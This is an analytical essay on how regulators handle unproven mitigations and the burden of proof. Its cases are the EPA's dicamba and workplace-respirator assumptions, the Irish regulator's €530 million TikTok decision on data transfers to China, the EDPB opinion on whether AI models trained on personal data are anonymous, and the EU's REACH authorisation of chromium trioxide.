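Halving the yearly rate leaves over-the-top spraying largely unchanged. The 2020 approval allowed four sprayings a year, of which only two could be over the top. A farmer can still spray over the top twice, at the same dose and in the same warm months, and loses only the earlier applications.

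The EPA set the 240-foot buffer at the distance where visible injury to plants falls to 10%, which it treats as a cautious substitute for a 5% loss of height. This is a sensible way to set a buffer for droplets, but it doesn't account for vapour. Farmers can also shrink or remove the buffer by using windbreaks, hooded sprayers and similar measures.

The half-acreage rule is the weakest of the new measures. It reduces what one grower sprays at once, but the grower can return on the third day and treat the rest, so the same amount of dicamba could go onto the same fields over a hot week.

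The EPA did respond to some of the earlier criticism. Its memo describes the harm to neighbours at length, including a fatal shooting, and the new labels have a common structure and a single maximum buffer distance. But the agency still judges the risk reasonable on the assumption that users follow the label, and it also assumes that workers wear the gloves and respirators they are supposed to. Its public account isn't entirely reliable either. The EPA's announcement lists a ban on spraying within 48 hours before forecast rain, but according to the decision memo, the agency replaced that ban with advice.

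### Replacing one untested restriction with another

Each time damage continued, the EPA changed several restrictions at once. The failure of the old set was then not direct evidence against the new one, which nobody had tried across millions of acres. The companies could show that an additive reduced vapour in a study, but it was already clear from the 2021 season that such a result might mean little in practice. By 2026, the EPA had tried three national sets of restrictions, and none had worked as intended. That record is a good reason to doubt the fourth set, even before examining its details.

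A regulator that refused every new restriction because an old one had failed would rule out improvements, and Minnesota's experience suggests that a stricter rule can help a great deal. But the EPA's choice of replacement is hard to defend, because the agency gave up national cut-off dates, for which it had some evidence from real use, and allowed spraying at temperatures at which Minnesota had banned it.

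The EPA explained that fixed dates can stop farmers from spraying when the weather is cool, and that growers in the South need to spray in the heat because their weeds grow early. States can still ask for their own dates. These arguments concern cost and convenience, and are not evidence that the new rule protects neighbours as well as the old one.

According to government records described in Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026), the EPA offered Bayer two ways to limit volatility in May 2025. It could ban spraying above 85°F, or allow spraying up to 95°F on a reduced area. Bayer chose the looser option, and the final rule closely resembles it. The EPA let the company choose between two levels of protection for other people's crops, which goes further than the discussions regulators often have with companies that must carry out restrictions. A week after publishing these records,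 the group sued for more records, on the role of former industry lobbyists at the EPA, according to its *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026).

### The growers' case and the petition

Palmer amaranth, the weed that worries growers most, can grow three inches a day and resists several herbicides. Once soybeans or cotton have come up, only three herbicides, including dicamba, still work on resistant weeds. Cotton growers in the South have pressed hardest for dicamba. The EPA received few damage reports from Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi, where farmers use it widely. Some growers sued in 2020 because they thought the restrictions were too strict.

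However, the benefit varies from farm to farm and is shrinking in places. The EPA rates it as high where weeds resist the alternatives and low where they already resist dicamba. In Tennessee, scientists found that the normal dose controlled only 40% to 60% of resistant Palmer amaranth. Continued spraying will probably produce more resistance.

The people who bear the damage from dicamba mostly don't benefit from its use. Soybean farmers can buy tolerant seed to protect their crop, but grape and peach growers can't. Peach growers also have more to lose per acre. In 2020, the EPA valued an acre of peaches at $7,300 and an acre of soybeans at $410.

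On 20 February 2026, four farming and environmental groups, including the National Family Farm Coalition, asked the Ninth Circuit to strike down the new approval. They argue that the EPA broke both the pesticide law and the Endangered Species Act, and they said they would ask for the same judges who ruled in 2020. The approval was still in force in September.

There is little public evidence so far about the 2026 season. Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety, one of the petitioners, said that observers in the Midwest had seen as much damage as ever, or more. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a party to the lawsuit and the Center for Biological Diversity published it without any counts. Still, it does not support the EPA's expectation that the new restrictions would work.

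### What the expiry date can achieve

The EPA says it will review the evidence after two seasons and then renew the approval, end it or change the restrictions. Two years is a much better interval than five, because a single season was enough to cast doubt on the 2020 measures. But the agency will rely partly on incident reports, which it believes miss most of the damage, and it says in its memo that changes from one year to the next do not predict future incidents. In its announcement, it did not specify a level of damage that would end the approval. The EPA could attribute a rise in reports to misuse or the weather, and it won't know which of a dozen restrictions caused a fall.

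Farmers also come to depend on a product before the evidence arrives. They choose their seed months before planting, and the EPA has told manufacturers to apply for renewal early enough to give farmers certainty. A refusal in 2028 would disrupt many farms, just as the manufacturers argued that the 2024 ruling would. The Arizona judge saw a danger in this argument, because a regulator could keep a product on the market unlawfully for years and then cite farmers' reliance on it as a reason to leave it there.

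## Whether to assume that chemical workers wear protective equipment

The EPA has been less consistent about protective equipment for industrial chemicals than for dicamba. In its first ten evaluations under the current law, the agency generally assumed that workers wore protective equipment. It dropped that assumption in 2021, banned it in 2024 and proposed to lift the ban in 2025. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against the agency for assuming that workers did not wear protective equipment.

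### How the EPA evaluates a chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers chemicals used in industry and in many consumer goods. Tens of thousands of these chemicals were already on the market when the Act passed, and for 40 years it did not require the EPA to evaluate any of them. Congress amended the Act in 2016, and the EPA must now select chemicals for priority review and evaluate each one within about three and a half years.

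The EPA evaluates a chemical under its "conditions of use", such as manufacturing it or stripping paint with it. The agency estimates how harmful the chemical is and how much of it people take in, then decides, without considering cost, whether the risk is "unreasonable". It must consider groups who face more danger than the general public, and the Act lists workers as an example.

If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule to remove that risk. Otherwise, it writes no rule. A rule can ban a use, cap the amount of the chemical in the air or require respirators.

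The dispute is about whether the EPA should count protective equipment when it evaluates a risk or only when it writes the rule. If the EPA judges a use acceptable because workers wear respirators, it writes no rule and gives up the chance to require them. Critics argued in lawsuits and public comments that counting equipment during the evaluation confuses evaluating a risk with managing it. Employers may still have duties under workplace safety law, but its limits can be much looser.

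### What a respirator does to the numbers

Safety regulators give each class of respirator an "assigned protection factor". A common half-face respirator has a factor of 10, which means that it should cut the amount of a chemical the wearer breathes in to a tenth. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 5 milligrams of a chemical per cubic metre, and the risk becomes unreasonable above 1 milligram. A worker without a respirator is exposed to five times the limit. Wearing the respirator would reduce the exposure to 0.5 milligrams, half the limit, and the EPA would find the use acceptable.

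A respirator's assigned protection factor is the level of protection it is expected to provide when the employer runs "a continuing, effective respiratory protection program". An evaluator who uses the full factor therefore assumes that workers wear their respirators, that the respirators fit well, and that the workers are well trained and supervised.

If only half the workers wear their respirators properly, that half breathes 0.5 milligrams and the other half breathes 5, which is five times the limit. The average is 2.75 milligrams, but no worker breathes that amount. The Act requires the EPA to consider the workers who are over the limit.

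The average does apply to a worker who wears the respirator for only part of a shift.

| Share of the shift with the respirator worn properly | Average exposure (mg per cubic metre) | Actual reduction | Within the limit of 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.5 | 10-fold | Yes |
| 90% | 0.95 | 5.3-fold | Only just |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1-fold | No |
| 50% | 2.75 | 1.8-fold | No |
| 0% | 5 | None | No |

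To stay within the limit, the worker must wear the respirator properly for about 89% of the shift. A better respirator hardly helps if the worker wears it for only half the shift. Raising the protection factor to 100 then lowers the average only from 2.75 to about 2.5, because nearly all the exposure comes from the hours without the respirator.

### From assuming use to excluding it

The EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025), a proposal to revise the rules for evaluations, recounts how the agency's policy changed. In the first ten evaluations, the EPA generally assumed, for many but not all uses, that employers supplied protective equipment and that workers got the full protection factor from it. It based these assumptions on its professional judgement and on public comments indicating that employers, particularly in industry,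 provide equipment and follow safety standards. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, a survey by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the EPA as assuming both that workplace controls existed and that they were followed.

Methylene chloride, a solvent in some paint strippers, was one of the first ten chemicals the EPA evaluated. Even assuming that workers wore protective equipment, the EPA found in 2020 that 47 of the chemical's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk to health, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*.

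In June 2021, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would revisit findings that depended on assuming workers wore protective equipment, and would instead consider equipment when writing rules. The agency made this binding in its *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). The rule requires the EPA to consider workers whose equipment is missing or ineffective, and bars it from counting any "exposure reduction based on assumed use of personal protective equipment" when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

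The EPA gave several reasons not to assume that chemical workers wear protective equipment. Federal workplace standards do not cover every worker, and some employers break them. Equipment may fit badly, not work properly, or give too little protection against the chemical. Many of the legal limits for individual chemicals are also old.

A second change increased the effect of the first. The EPA had previously judged each use of a chemical separately, but the 2024 rule required a single finding for the whole chemical, and one use that posed an unreasonable risk was enough to decide it. In January 2025, for example, the EPA found that DINP, a plastic softener, posed an unreasonable risk because of four of its 47 uses, which accounted for about 3% of the amount produced. All 47 uses then went forward to the rule-writing stage. If the EPA didn't assume that workers in one kind of workshop wore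 respirators, that could therefore change its finding for the whole chemical.

### Whether the 2025 proposal restores the assumption

In September 2025, after another change of administration, the EPA proposed to replace the ban. Commentators disagree about what the new text would do. Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026* says the EPA could again assume in most circumstances that workers use compliant equipment. Harvard EELP's online tracker of federal rules, *Chemical Risk Evaluations* (2025), says the EPA would consider the equipment that workers "should use". The industrial hygienists' association's *EPA Proposes to Change How Chemical Risk Evaluations Are Conducted Under TSCA* (AIHA, 2025) reports only that the EPA would consider available information on equipment use.

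The hygienists' reading is the closest to the text. Under the proposal, the EPA "will take into account reasonably available information on the implementation and use" of equipment and other workplace controls. This wording refers to what employers and workers do, not what they should do, and it does not require the EPA to assume that anyone wears a respirator.

But Mondaq's prediction may still prove right in practice. The proposal removes the ban on assuming that workers use protective equipment and does not specify what the EPA should do when it has no information. The agency also said its first ten evaluations relied on "reasonably available information", which consisted largely of assurances about what employers generally do. An official could therefore make that assumption again under the new text.

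The 2024 rule clearly forbids credit for assumed respirator use, so respirators don't count if nobody has measured their use. It is less clear whether the rule also forbids credit for documented use. Some commenters think it does, but the wording seems to allow credit for a company with good records.

In its regulatory agenda, the government predicted that the proposal would be final in July 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The EPA does not seem to have issued a final version by early December. Until it does, the 2024 rule remains in force. Industry groups and unions have challenged that rule in court, but the judges have paused the case while the EPA reconsiders the rule.

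### The arguments, and the missing data

The unions think the 2024 rule is too weak. According to Harvard EELP, they argue that the Act forbids the EPA to consider any use of protective equipment, assumed or documented, when it evaluates a risk. UCSF PRHE (2025), a reproductive health programme at the University of California, San Francisco, defended the 2024 revisions as "important improvements" and reminded the EPA that it must use the best available science.

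Industry commenters objected that the rule treats employers as habitual lawbreakers and keeps relevant facts out of the evaluation. The EPA now largely agrees, arguing in the 2025 proposal that the Act requires it to consider all reasonably available information and that the 2024 wording favours information about equipment that fails over information about equipment that works. This criticism is fair, since the wording singles out missing and ineffective equipment. It would justify considering evidence of good practice, but not assuming good practice without evidence.

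Neither side has estimated what share of workers wear their respirators properly. The EPA explains its changes of position by citing comments, professional judgement and the possibility that employers break the rules, but it cites no survey of use and no measurements of fit. Use and fit determine which row of the table applies, and both would vary a great deal between a large chemical plant with its own safety staff and a two-person firm that refinishes bathtubs, so a single national rate would not be enough.

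The Act lets the EPA seek better information by ordering companies to carry out tests. But as of mid-2026, it had issued no test orders since October 2024, and it had postponed until May 2027 the deadline for companies to submit existing health and safety studies on 16 chemicals. In the European Union, a company that wants authorisation for a dangerous chemical must itself supply representative exposure data.

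Compliance with workplace law can be a misleading substitute for data on whether workers wear protective equipment. The federal workplace limit for methylene chloride is 25 parts per million over eight hours, while the EPA set a limit of 2 in 2024. An employer whose air contains 20 parts per million meets the workplace limit without giving anyone a respirator, but the workers breathe ten times the EPA's limit. The EPA could therefore learn very little about respirator use from even perfect compliance with the older limit.

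### The appeals court ruling of September 2026

The EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. On 15 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the judges rejected the EPA's assumption that workers do not use protective equipment because it lacked substantial evidence and conflicted with past practice and workplace standards. They also rejected the EPA's single risk finding for the whole chemical and questioned whether the agency had shown that its lower exposure limits were necessary.

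Bergeson (2026) writes in *The East Fork Decision* that the Act's "substantial evidence" test is stricter than the usual test for agency decisions, and that the EPA needs a strong justification to dismiss information in its files.

This makes it risky for the EPA to give an unmeasured mitigation no credit. The Fifth Circuit treated "no credit" as a factual claim that the EPA had to prove, though the agency may see it as a rule about who has to produce evidence. The burden of proof therefore falls on the EPA, even though it is employers who know what happens in their workshops. An employer that has never checked whether its workers wear respirators is better off than under the 2024 rule, where the lack of records would count against it.

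The ruling does not entitle the EPA to assume without evidence that everyone wears the equipment. In the first dicamba case, the Ninth Circuit faulted the agency for assuming that farmers could follow a label when the evidence suggested otherwise. In May 2026, the same court sent back an EPA rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated, though that case involved a different part of the Act. To defend its evaluations in court, the EPA will probably need data on how workers use the equipment, whether it assumes that they wear it or that they don't.

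For now, the uncertainty about protective equipment favours continued use of methylene chloride. The bans and lower exposure limits no longer apply, so workers have only the protection they already had under other rules.

The EPA can still require protective equipment after it finds an unreasonable risk. In 2026, it completed its evaluation of 1,2-dichloroethane, a chemical used mainly to make PVC plastic, and identified 15 uses that drive the risk to workers. It plans a rule with engineering controls, exposure limits and protective equipment where appropriate, according to National Law Review. Such rules can take years. The EPA finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and should have issued a final rule within two years, but it had not done so by mid-2026.

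### The opposite default for new chemicals

The Act treats missing information differently when a chemical is not yet on the market. A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the EPA and wait for a decision, which is supposed to take 90 days. The company can go ahead without restrictions only if the EPA finds the chemical "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If the EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, or finds the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, it must issue an order restricting or prohibiting the chemical to the extent necessary to protect people and the environment.

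Reviews now usually end in restrictions. In roughly the first half of 2026, the EPA made only 13 "not likely" findings, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms. Beveridge & Diamond report that in every other completed review, the agency found that the chemical or its proposed new use "may present an unreasonable risk", which leads to an order. The firm does not separately count cases in which the main problem was missing information, so it is unclear how often that alone triggers an order. In the first six months of the year, the EPA also published 64 final rules and 56 proposed ones to control significant new uses of chemicals that had been through this review.

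This default encourages companies to produce evidence, because those with poor data can expect restrictions. It also has drawbacks. On 1 June 2026, the EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions and regularly missed the 90-day deadline. Delays can keep an older, more dangerous chemical in use if the new one would have replaced it. And when almost every new chemical gets the same finding, buyers and workers can learn little from it about which ones are dangerous.

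An order can make wearing respirators a legal requirement for a particular chemical instead of an assumption in the EPA's calculation, but someone still has to check that workers wear them.

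## TikTok's data transfers to China and the duty to prove protection

In the dispute over respirators, an American court made the EPA justify its assumption that workers did not wear them. European data protection law puts the burden on the company instead. A company that sends people's data to a country with weaker privacy law breaks the law if it can't show that its mitigations protect the data there, even if nobody has misused the data. Ireland's privacy regulator applied this rule to TikTok in 2025 and fined it €530 million. The regulator also ordered TikTok to stop transferring data to China, but the company could still do so more than a year later.

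### The rule on sending data abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A company that wants to send personal data out of the EEA must first check whether the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the destination country protects data well enough. Data Protection Commission (2025), the Irish regulator's announcement of the TikTok decision, lists 15 countries and territories with such a finding, including Japan and the United Kingdom but not China.

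Without an adequacy decision, the company needs another legal basis. It usually signs standard contractual clauses, a text written by the European Commission in which the recipient abroad promises to handle the data by European standards. But the contract binds only the companies that sign it, not the police or intelligence services in the recipient's country, so the company must check whether that country's law would let the authorities take the data anyway. If it would, the company must add "supplementary measures", such as encryption, that bring protection up to European standards. If no measure can do this, the data must stay in Europe.

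Transferred data must receive protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to the standard clauses in 2020 in Schrems II, a case named after Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner who had complained about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The court struck down the adequacy decision that then covered many American companies, because of US surveillance law. It upheld the standard clauses but required exporters to check whether the clauses work in the destination country and to stop the transfers if they don't.

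The Data Protection Commission points out in its summary of the case that no authority approves these transfers in advance. The exporter assesses its own mitigations first, and a regulator may not review them for years. Under EU chemicals law, by contrast, an applicant has to make its case before it gets permission.

The GDPR's accountability principle gives the rule force. Under Article 5(2), a company is responsible for complying with the law's basic principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 also requires it to take measures that allow it to demonstrate this. A company that can't show it has protected its data is therefore in breach, even if the protection was perfect.

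### Where the Board found no technical solution

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, turned the judgment into practical guidance in its Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021. The Board examined typical transfers and considered whether any technical measure could prevent a foreign government from accessing the data.

The European Data Protection Board found effective safeguards for some transfers. A company can store an encrypted backup abroad if the encryption is strong and the keys stay in Europe. It can also send researchers data with the names replaced by codes, if only the company can link the codes back to people and authorities in the receiving country could not identify anyone from other information they hold.

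The Board could find no effective measure for two common situations. In one, a cloud provider abroad needs to work on readable data. In the other, a company gives staff or partners abroad remote access to readable data for ordinary business purposes. Encryption doesn't help when an employee has to read a user's record, because the employee needs it decrypted. If the local authorities can compel the employee, they can get what the employee sees. The Board also thought that contracts and internal rules would generally not stop the authorities by themselves.

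This conclusion applies only where the authorities' powers exceed what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and where those powers apply to the data in practice. An exporter may transfer data without extra measures if it can show, in a detailed report, that it has no reason to believe laws granting such powers will be applied to its data. The recipient's experience can help show this, but the Board would not accept the absence of past requests as decisive. TikTok's transfers closely resembled the Board's remote-access case, so its defence depended largely on showing that the Chinese laws did not apply to its data.

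### TikTok's argument about Chinese law

TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. Its Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for its European users' data. According to the full text of the Data Protection Commission's decision, *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited April 2025* (2025), TikTok told the regulator that it kept this data on servers in the United States and Singapore, and later also in Malaysia. ByteDance group staff in China routinely opened it remotely for purposes that included security, research, analytics, payments, customer support and content moderation. European regulators treat such access as a transfer to China, even if the data only appears on a screen, and TikTok accepted this.

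In its own assessments of Chinese law, TikTok found that China fell short of EU standards on privacy regulation, government access to data, independent supervision, people's right to seek redress and international commitments. The laws it examined included those on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence work. TikTok acknowledged that problems in the Chinese legal framework would rule out a finding of essential equivalence.

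TikTok argued that these Chinese laws didn't matter for its transfers because of a "territoriality principle". Under this principle, Chinese law generally applies only within China, so Chinese authorities may not compel anyone to hand over data stored in another country. They would have to ask that country's government for help.

The regulator sent TikTok a preliminary draft of its decision in May 2023. In it, the regulator objected that some of the Chinese laws might apply outside China, and that TikTok had not shown that the principle protected data that people in China were opening on their computers.

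TikTok replied with substantial legal evidence. Ke Xu, a law professor in Beijing, argued that the power to judge an act committed abroad does not include the power to enforce a demand there. A Chinese court might be able to try a foreigner for a crime against China, for example, but this would not entitle the police to collect evidence on a server in Singapore. The law firm Clifford Chance reported that it had not seen the authorities compel anyone in China to disclose data stored abroad. Fangda Partners, a Chinese law firm, said that TikTok's December 2022 assessment described Chinese law correctly, but TikTok had also hired the lawyer who wrote this opinion to help prepare its assessments.

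The regulator accepted that Xu's opinion dealt with the first objection, about data while it was outside China, but the second objection remained. When an employee in China opens a record, the employee's computer processes a temporary copy of it in China. Bateman's *Data transfers at the Irish courts* gives the example of data loaded into the memory of an engineer's laptop in Beijing. TikTok's lawyers had written at length about the servers but very little about the computers that employees in China used to open the data.

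### What the regulator did not have to prove

The Irish regulator ruled on 30 April 2025 that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection. TikTok lost because it had not ruled out the possibility that Chinese law would allow the authorities to demand data from a laptop in Beijing. The regulator did not establish that the law would allow this, or find that the authorities had obtained anyone's data.

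The gap also undermined TikTok's supplementary measures, which included encryption, access controls, contracts within the group and procedures for handling law enforcement requests. During the inquiry, the regulator asked which promises in the older version of the standard clauses might fail in practice. TikTok answered that it considered none at risk and that the extra measures reflected best practice. In the regulator's view, a company that had not properly assessed the danger could not choose the right protection against it. *International data transfers*, a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, similarly attributes the later failures to the incomplete analysis of territoriality.

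The decision had four parts:

- a fine of €485 million for the unlawful transfers
- a fine of €45 million for a privacy policy that, until December 2022, did not tell users that their data went to China or that staff there could open it remotely
- an order to suspend the transfers, which would take effect six months after the time for an appeal ran out
- an order to stop processing in China any European data that the remote access had brought there by then

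None of the other European regulators objected to the draft. TikTok called the decision unfair. Duball's *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban* reports the company's complaint that the regulator had singled it out for using a legal mechanism that thousands of other companies rely on. The mechanism is common, but using it has not been enough by itself since 2020, and few exporters' own assessments are likely to be as critical of the destination country's laws as TikTok's were. The company also said the decision focused on a period years earlier and did not take proper account of Project Clover, its later multibillion-euro programme to store European data in a separate, closely controlled environment.

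### Data stored in China after all

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had wrongly maintained that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. On 19 February 2025, it learned internally that some of the data was there. Two days later, the Irish regulator sent its draft decision to the other European authorities, which had four weeks to object. On the last day of that period, 21 March, TikTok told the regulator that it would need to correct some earlier statements. In April, it explained what had happened. By then it had moved the data to Singapore and deleted the copies in China.

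According to Duball, TikTok said that only limited data was affected and that Project Clover was "working as intended" because its monitoring had found the problem. This argument has some merit, since a company with no monitoring might never have found the data, and regulators should not discourage companies from looking. But the discovery also showed that TikTok had been wrong about a basic fact for more than three years of an official inquiry.

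TikTok's legal defence depended on where the data was stored. Its territoriality argument applied only to data stored outside China, and its own submissions accepted that data stored in China falls under Chinese jurisdiction. Its 2023 assessment expressly made its favourable conclusion conditional on storage outside China. The expert opinions therefore gave TikTok no defence for the data on the Chinese servers, even if they were entirely correct.

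Of the three questions a regulator can ask about any mitigation, TikTok's lawyers were arguing about whether the measure would prevent harm. But for some of the data, the measure was not in place at all, and finding that out required someone to check the servers because no legal opinion could have revealed it.

The correction came too late for the regulator to include the stored data in its decision, which covers only remote access. The regulator expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information, and on 4 July 2025 it opened a second inquiry, which covers the storage.

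### The appeal

TikTok appealed. An appeal automatically postpones the fines but not a suspension order, according to the Irish High Court's *2025 IEHC 619*, so TikTok also asked for a pause on the order. The dates of most of the steps below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*.

| Date | Step | Effect on the transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2021 | The regulator opens its inquiry | They continue |
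| May 2025 | The regulator announces the fines and the suspension order | They must stop after the six-month period |
| November 2025 | The High Court pauses the order | They continue |
| April 2026 | The Supreme Court keeps the pause in place | They continue |
| June 2026 | The High Court upholds the breaches but cancels the order | They continue while the regulator reconsiders |

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the High Court granted the pause because it thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok from a suspension would be almost impossible to quantify. TikTok might also have had no way to recover its losses if it won, because the regulator is immune from being sued, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. Courts normally weigh such factors when deciding whether to pause an order, but they favour the company, because a business can document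 what it would cost to rebuild its systems, while there is no way to show how much secret surveillance might take place in the meantime.

The High Court's main judgment rejected most of TikTok's 11 grounds of appeal, for reasons set out in *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. TikTok had argued that under Schrems II an exporter only needs to satisfy itself that the data is protected, but the court considered this unworkable. If the law requires an assessment, the judge wrote, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment", and a regulator can check whether the assessment is adequate. The regulator only has to find a gap in the company's assessment and doesn't have to study Chinese law for itself.

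The Fifth Circuit gave the EPA no such help when it ruled on methylene chloride. Much of the difference comes from the two statutes. US chemicals law requires the EPA to support its finding of risk with substantial evidence, while the GDPR requires the company to demonstrate that it complies.

Even so, the Irish regulator lost on the suspension order. It had refused to consider a third opinion by Xu, which TikTok submitted in March 2025, after the draft decision had gone to the other authorities. It had also concluded, without explaining why, that Project Clover's privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes), did not justify a different order. The judge decided that these errors did not affect the finding that TikTok broke the law but might have affected the orders. He cancelled both orders and told the regulator to reconsider.

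The burden of proof therefore helped the regulator to establish a breach, but not to stop the transfers. To stop them, it had to give its own reasons for rejecting the company's latest mitigation. Such reasons may exist, because the Board's guidance suggests that Project Clover could not solve the problem for any data that staff in China still open in readable form. It might solve the problem if they see only coded data or statistics that cannot identify anyone.

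The regulator also had to judge a mitigation that kept changing. TikTok submitted five assessments between 2021 and 2024, moved to a new version of the standard clauses partway through, and asked for a new preliminary draft to reflect what it had built since the first. A company should improve its protection when a regulator criticises it, but if each improvement restarts the evaluation, the company may never have to show that the measures in use at any given time were good enough. The regulator dealt with this by judging the breach on the period up to May 2023 and considering later changes only when choosing the orders. The court did not overturn the first part of that approach, and it seems a sensible way to assess measures that keep changing.

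At the end of June 2026, the regulator's chair, Des Hogan, said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to impose new measures. Halpin adds in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* that TikTok could appeal against those as well. TikTok can keep sending the data until there is a new order, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*.

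The outcome on the fines is less clear. Stanciuc and Bateman both report that the court upheld the €530 million, but they were describing the main judgment, and the judge dealt with the fines in a separate ruling on 30 June, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026). Irish fines also take a long time to collect because a court has to confirm them first. By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion that the regulator had imposed in total, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A company that can profit from a practice for years before paying a fine has less reason to produce good evidence early.

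### Whether the company should carry the burden

The best argument for this rule is that the company knows far more than the regulator. TikTok decided which staff in China could see European data, built the systems they used and held the records of what they opened. It could also have avoided the question of Chinese law by moving the work to staff elsewhere, though this might have been expensive.

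But the rule can demand proof of something that nobody can fully prove. TikTok says that it has never received a request for European data from the Chinese authorities and has never given them any. Even if that is true, TikTok can't show that no request will come, and it doesn't control how China interprets its security laws. Smaller exporters can't afford to hire professors and international law firms, so a strict duty of proof may favour large companies that can produce more documentation.

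This second objection is serious, but it doesn't fit the TikTok case well. The regulator asked TikTok to address a specific and fairly obvious weakness, the data on computers in China, not to provide certainty about what the Chinese state would do in future. It pointed out the weakness in a draft almost two years before the final decision, and TikTok responded with more evidence about servers in other countries.

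A worse problem is that, under this rule, the regulator mainly tests a company's written assessment. Reading the assessment can reveal gaps in its argument, but not false statements about where the data is stored. If TikTok's lawyers had made a convincing case about the laptops, the company might have won while some of the data was stored on Chinese servers.

### AI models said to contain no personal data

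The European Data Protection Board has applied the same principle to AI. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it adopted Opinion 28/2024, which deals partly with whether an AI model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The answer matters to developers because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, the people whose data trained it have no GDPR rights over the model itself, such as the right to have their data erased.

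A language model consists of numbers adjusted during training rather than stored documents, but it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, including names and contact details. The Board therefore refused to treat all such models as anonymous and told regulators to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data, even by accident, by asking it questions. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

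A developer that claims anonymity has to document why. The Board suggests that regulators look for, among other things:

- how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, and whether it removed personal data it did not need
- any training methods that limit what a model can memorise about one person
- the attacks the developer considered, and how well the model should resist them in theory
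- who tested the model against such attacks, when, how thoroughly and with what results

If the regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability under Article 5(2). Weak documentation can therefore be a breach by itself, even if nobody has extracted any personal data. The opinion guides national regulators and does not decide any particular company's case.

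This claim is easier to test than TikTok's claim about Chinese law, because the developer can attack its own model and count how often it leaks personal data. But a test that finds no leaks doesn't show that the model never leaks. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 random attempts to obtain personal data and all of them fail. If the true chance of success per attempt is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 0.0003. The test therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a leak rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, a million similar questions from users could produce about 300 leaks.

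The calculation also assumes that real users behave like the testers. A determined attacker will look for the questions most likely to succeed, and may find a method that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. The Board accounts for some of this by asking regulators to consider who can reach the model. A model that only a company's own staff can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download and examine. But the Board doesn't put a number on "insignificant", so a developer has to decide how much testing is enough and defend that choice to a regulator.

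## Chromium trioxide and the annulled European approval

European data protection law let TikTok start its transfers and defend them later, but REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, requires a company to make its case before the European Commission may let it use one of the most dangerous substances. In 2020, the Commission approved chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, although the evidence on workers' exposure was poor, and told the companies to supply better data afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice annulled most of that approval in April 2023. A year later, the companies could still use the chemical, but the safety conditions in the approval no longer applied.

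### How authorisation works

Annex XIV of REACH lists substances that nobody may use or supply after a "sunset date" without authorisation. The EU added chromium trioxide to the list in April 2013 because it causes cancer and genetic mutations, and its sunset date was 21 September 2017. Platers dissolve it in baths to give metal parts a hard coating that resists corrosion. The danger comes from the form of chromium it contains, hexavalent chromium, which workers can breathe in.

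A company can get authorisation in two ways. The first is to show that the risk is adequately controlled, which generally requires a known threshold below which the substance does no harm. In a later decision, the European Commission (2024) ruled out this route for chromium trioxide because the substance has no such threshold. The second way is to show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk to health and the environment and that there is no suitable alternative.

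The applicant must supply the evidence for both. It must estimate people's exposure to the substance from properly measured, representative data, describe its risk management measures (REACH's term for mitigations), and analyse the alternatives. Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then give opinions. One assesses the risk, including whether the mitigations are appropriate and effective, and the other weighs the costs and benefits and examines the alternatives. The Commission then decides, and it must refuse if the applicant has not proved its case.

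Because of the condition on alternatives, a company cannot get permission under this route if a safer substance would do the job, even if its ventilation and respirators are excellent.

REACH also has a transitional rule that allows a company that applies at least 18 months before the sunset date to continue after that date until the Commission decides. For chromium trioxide, the deadline to apply was 21 March 2016.

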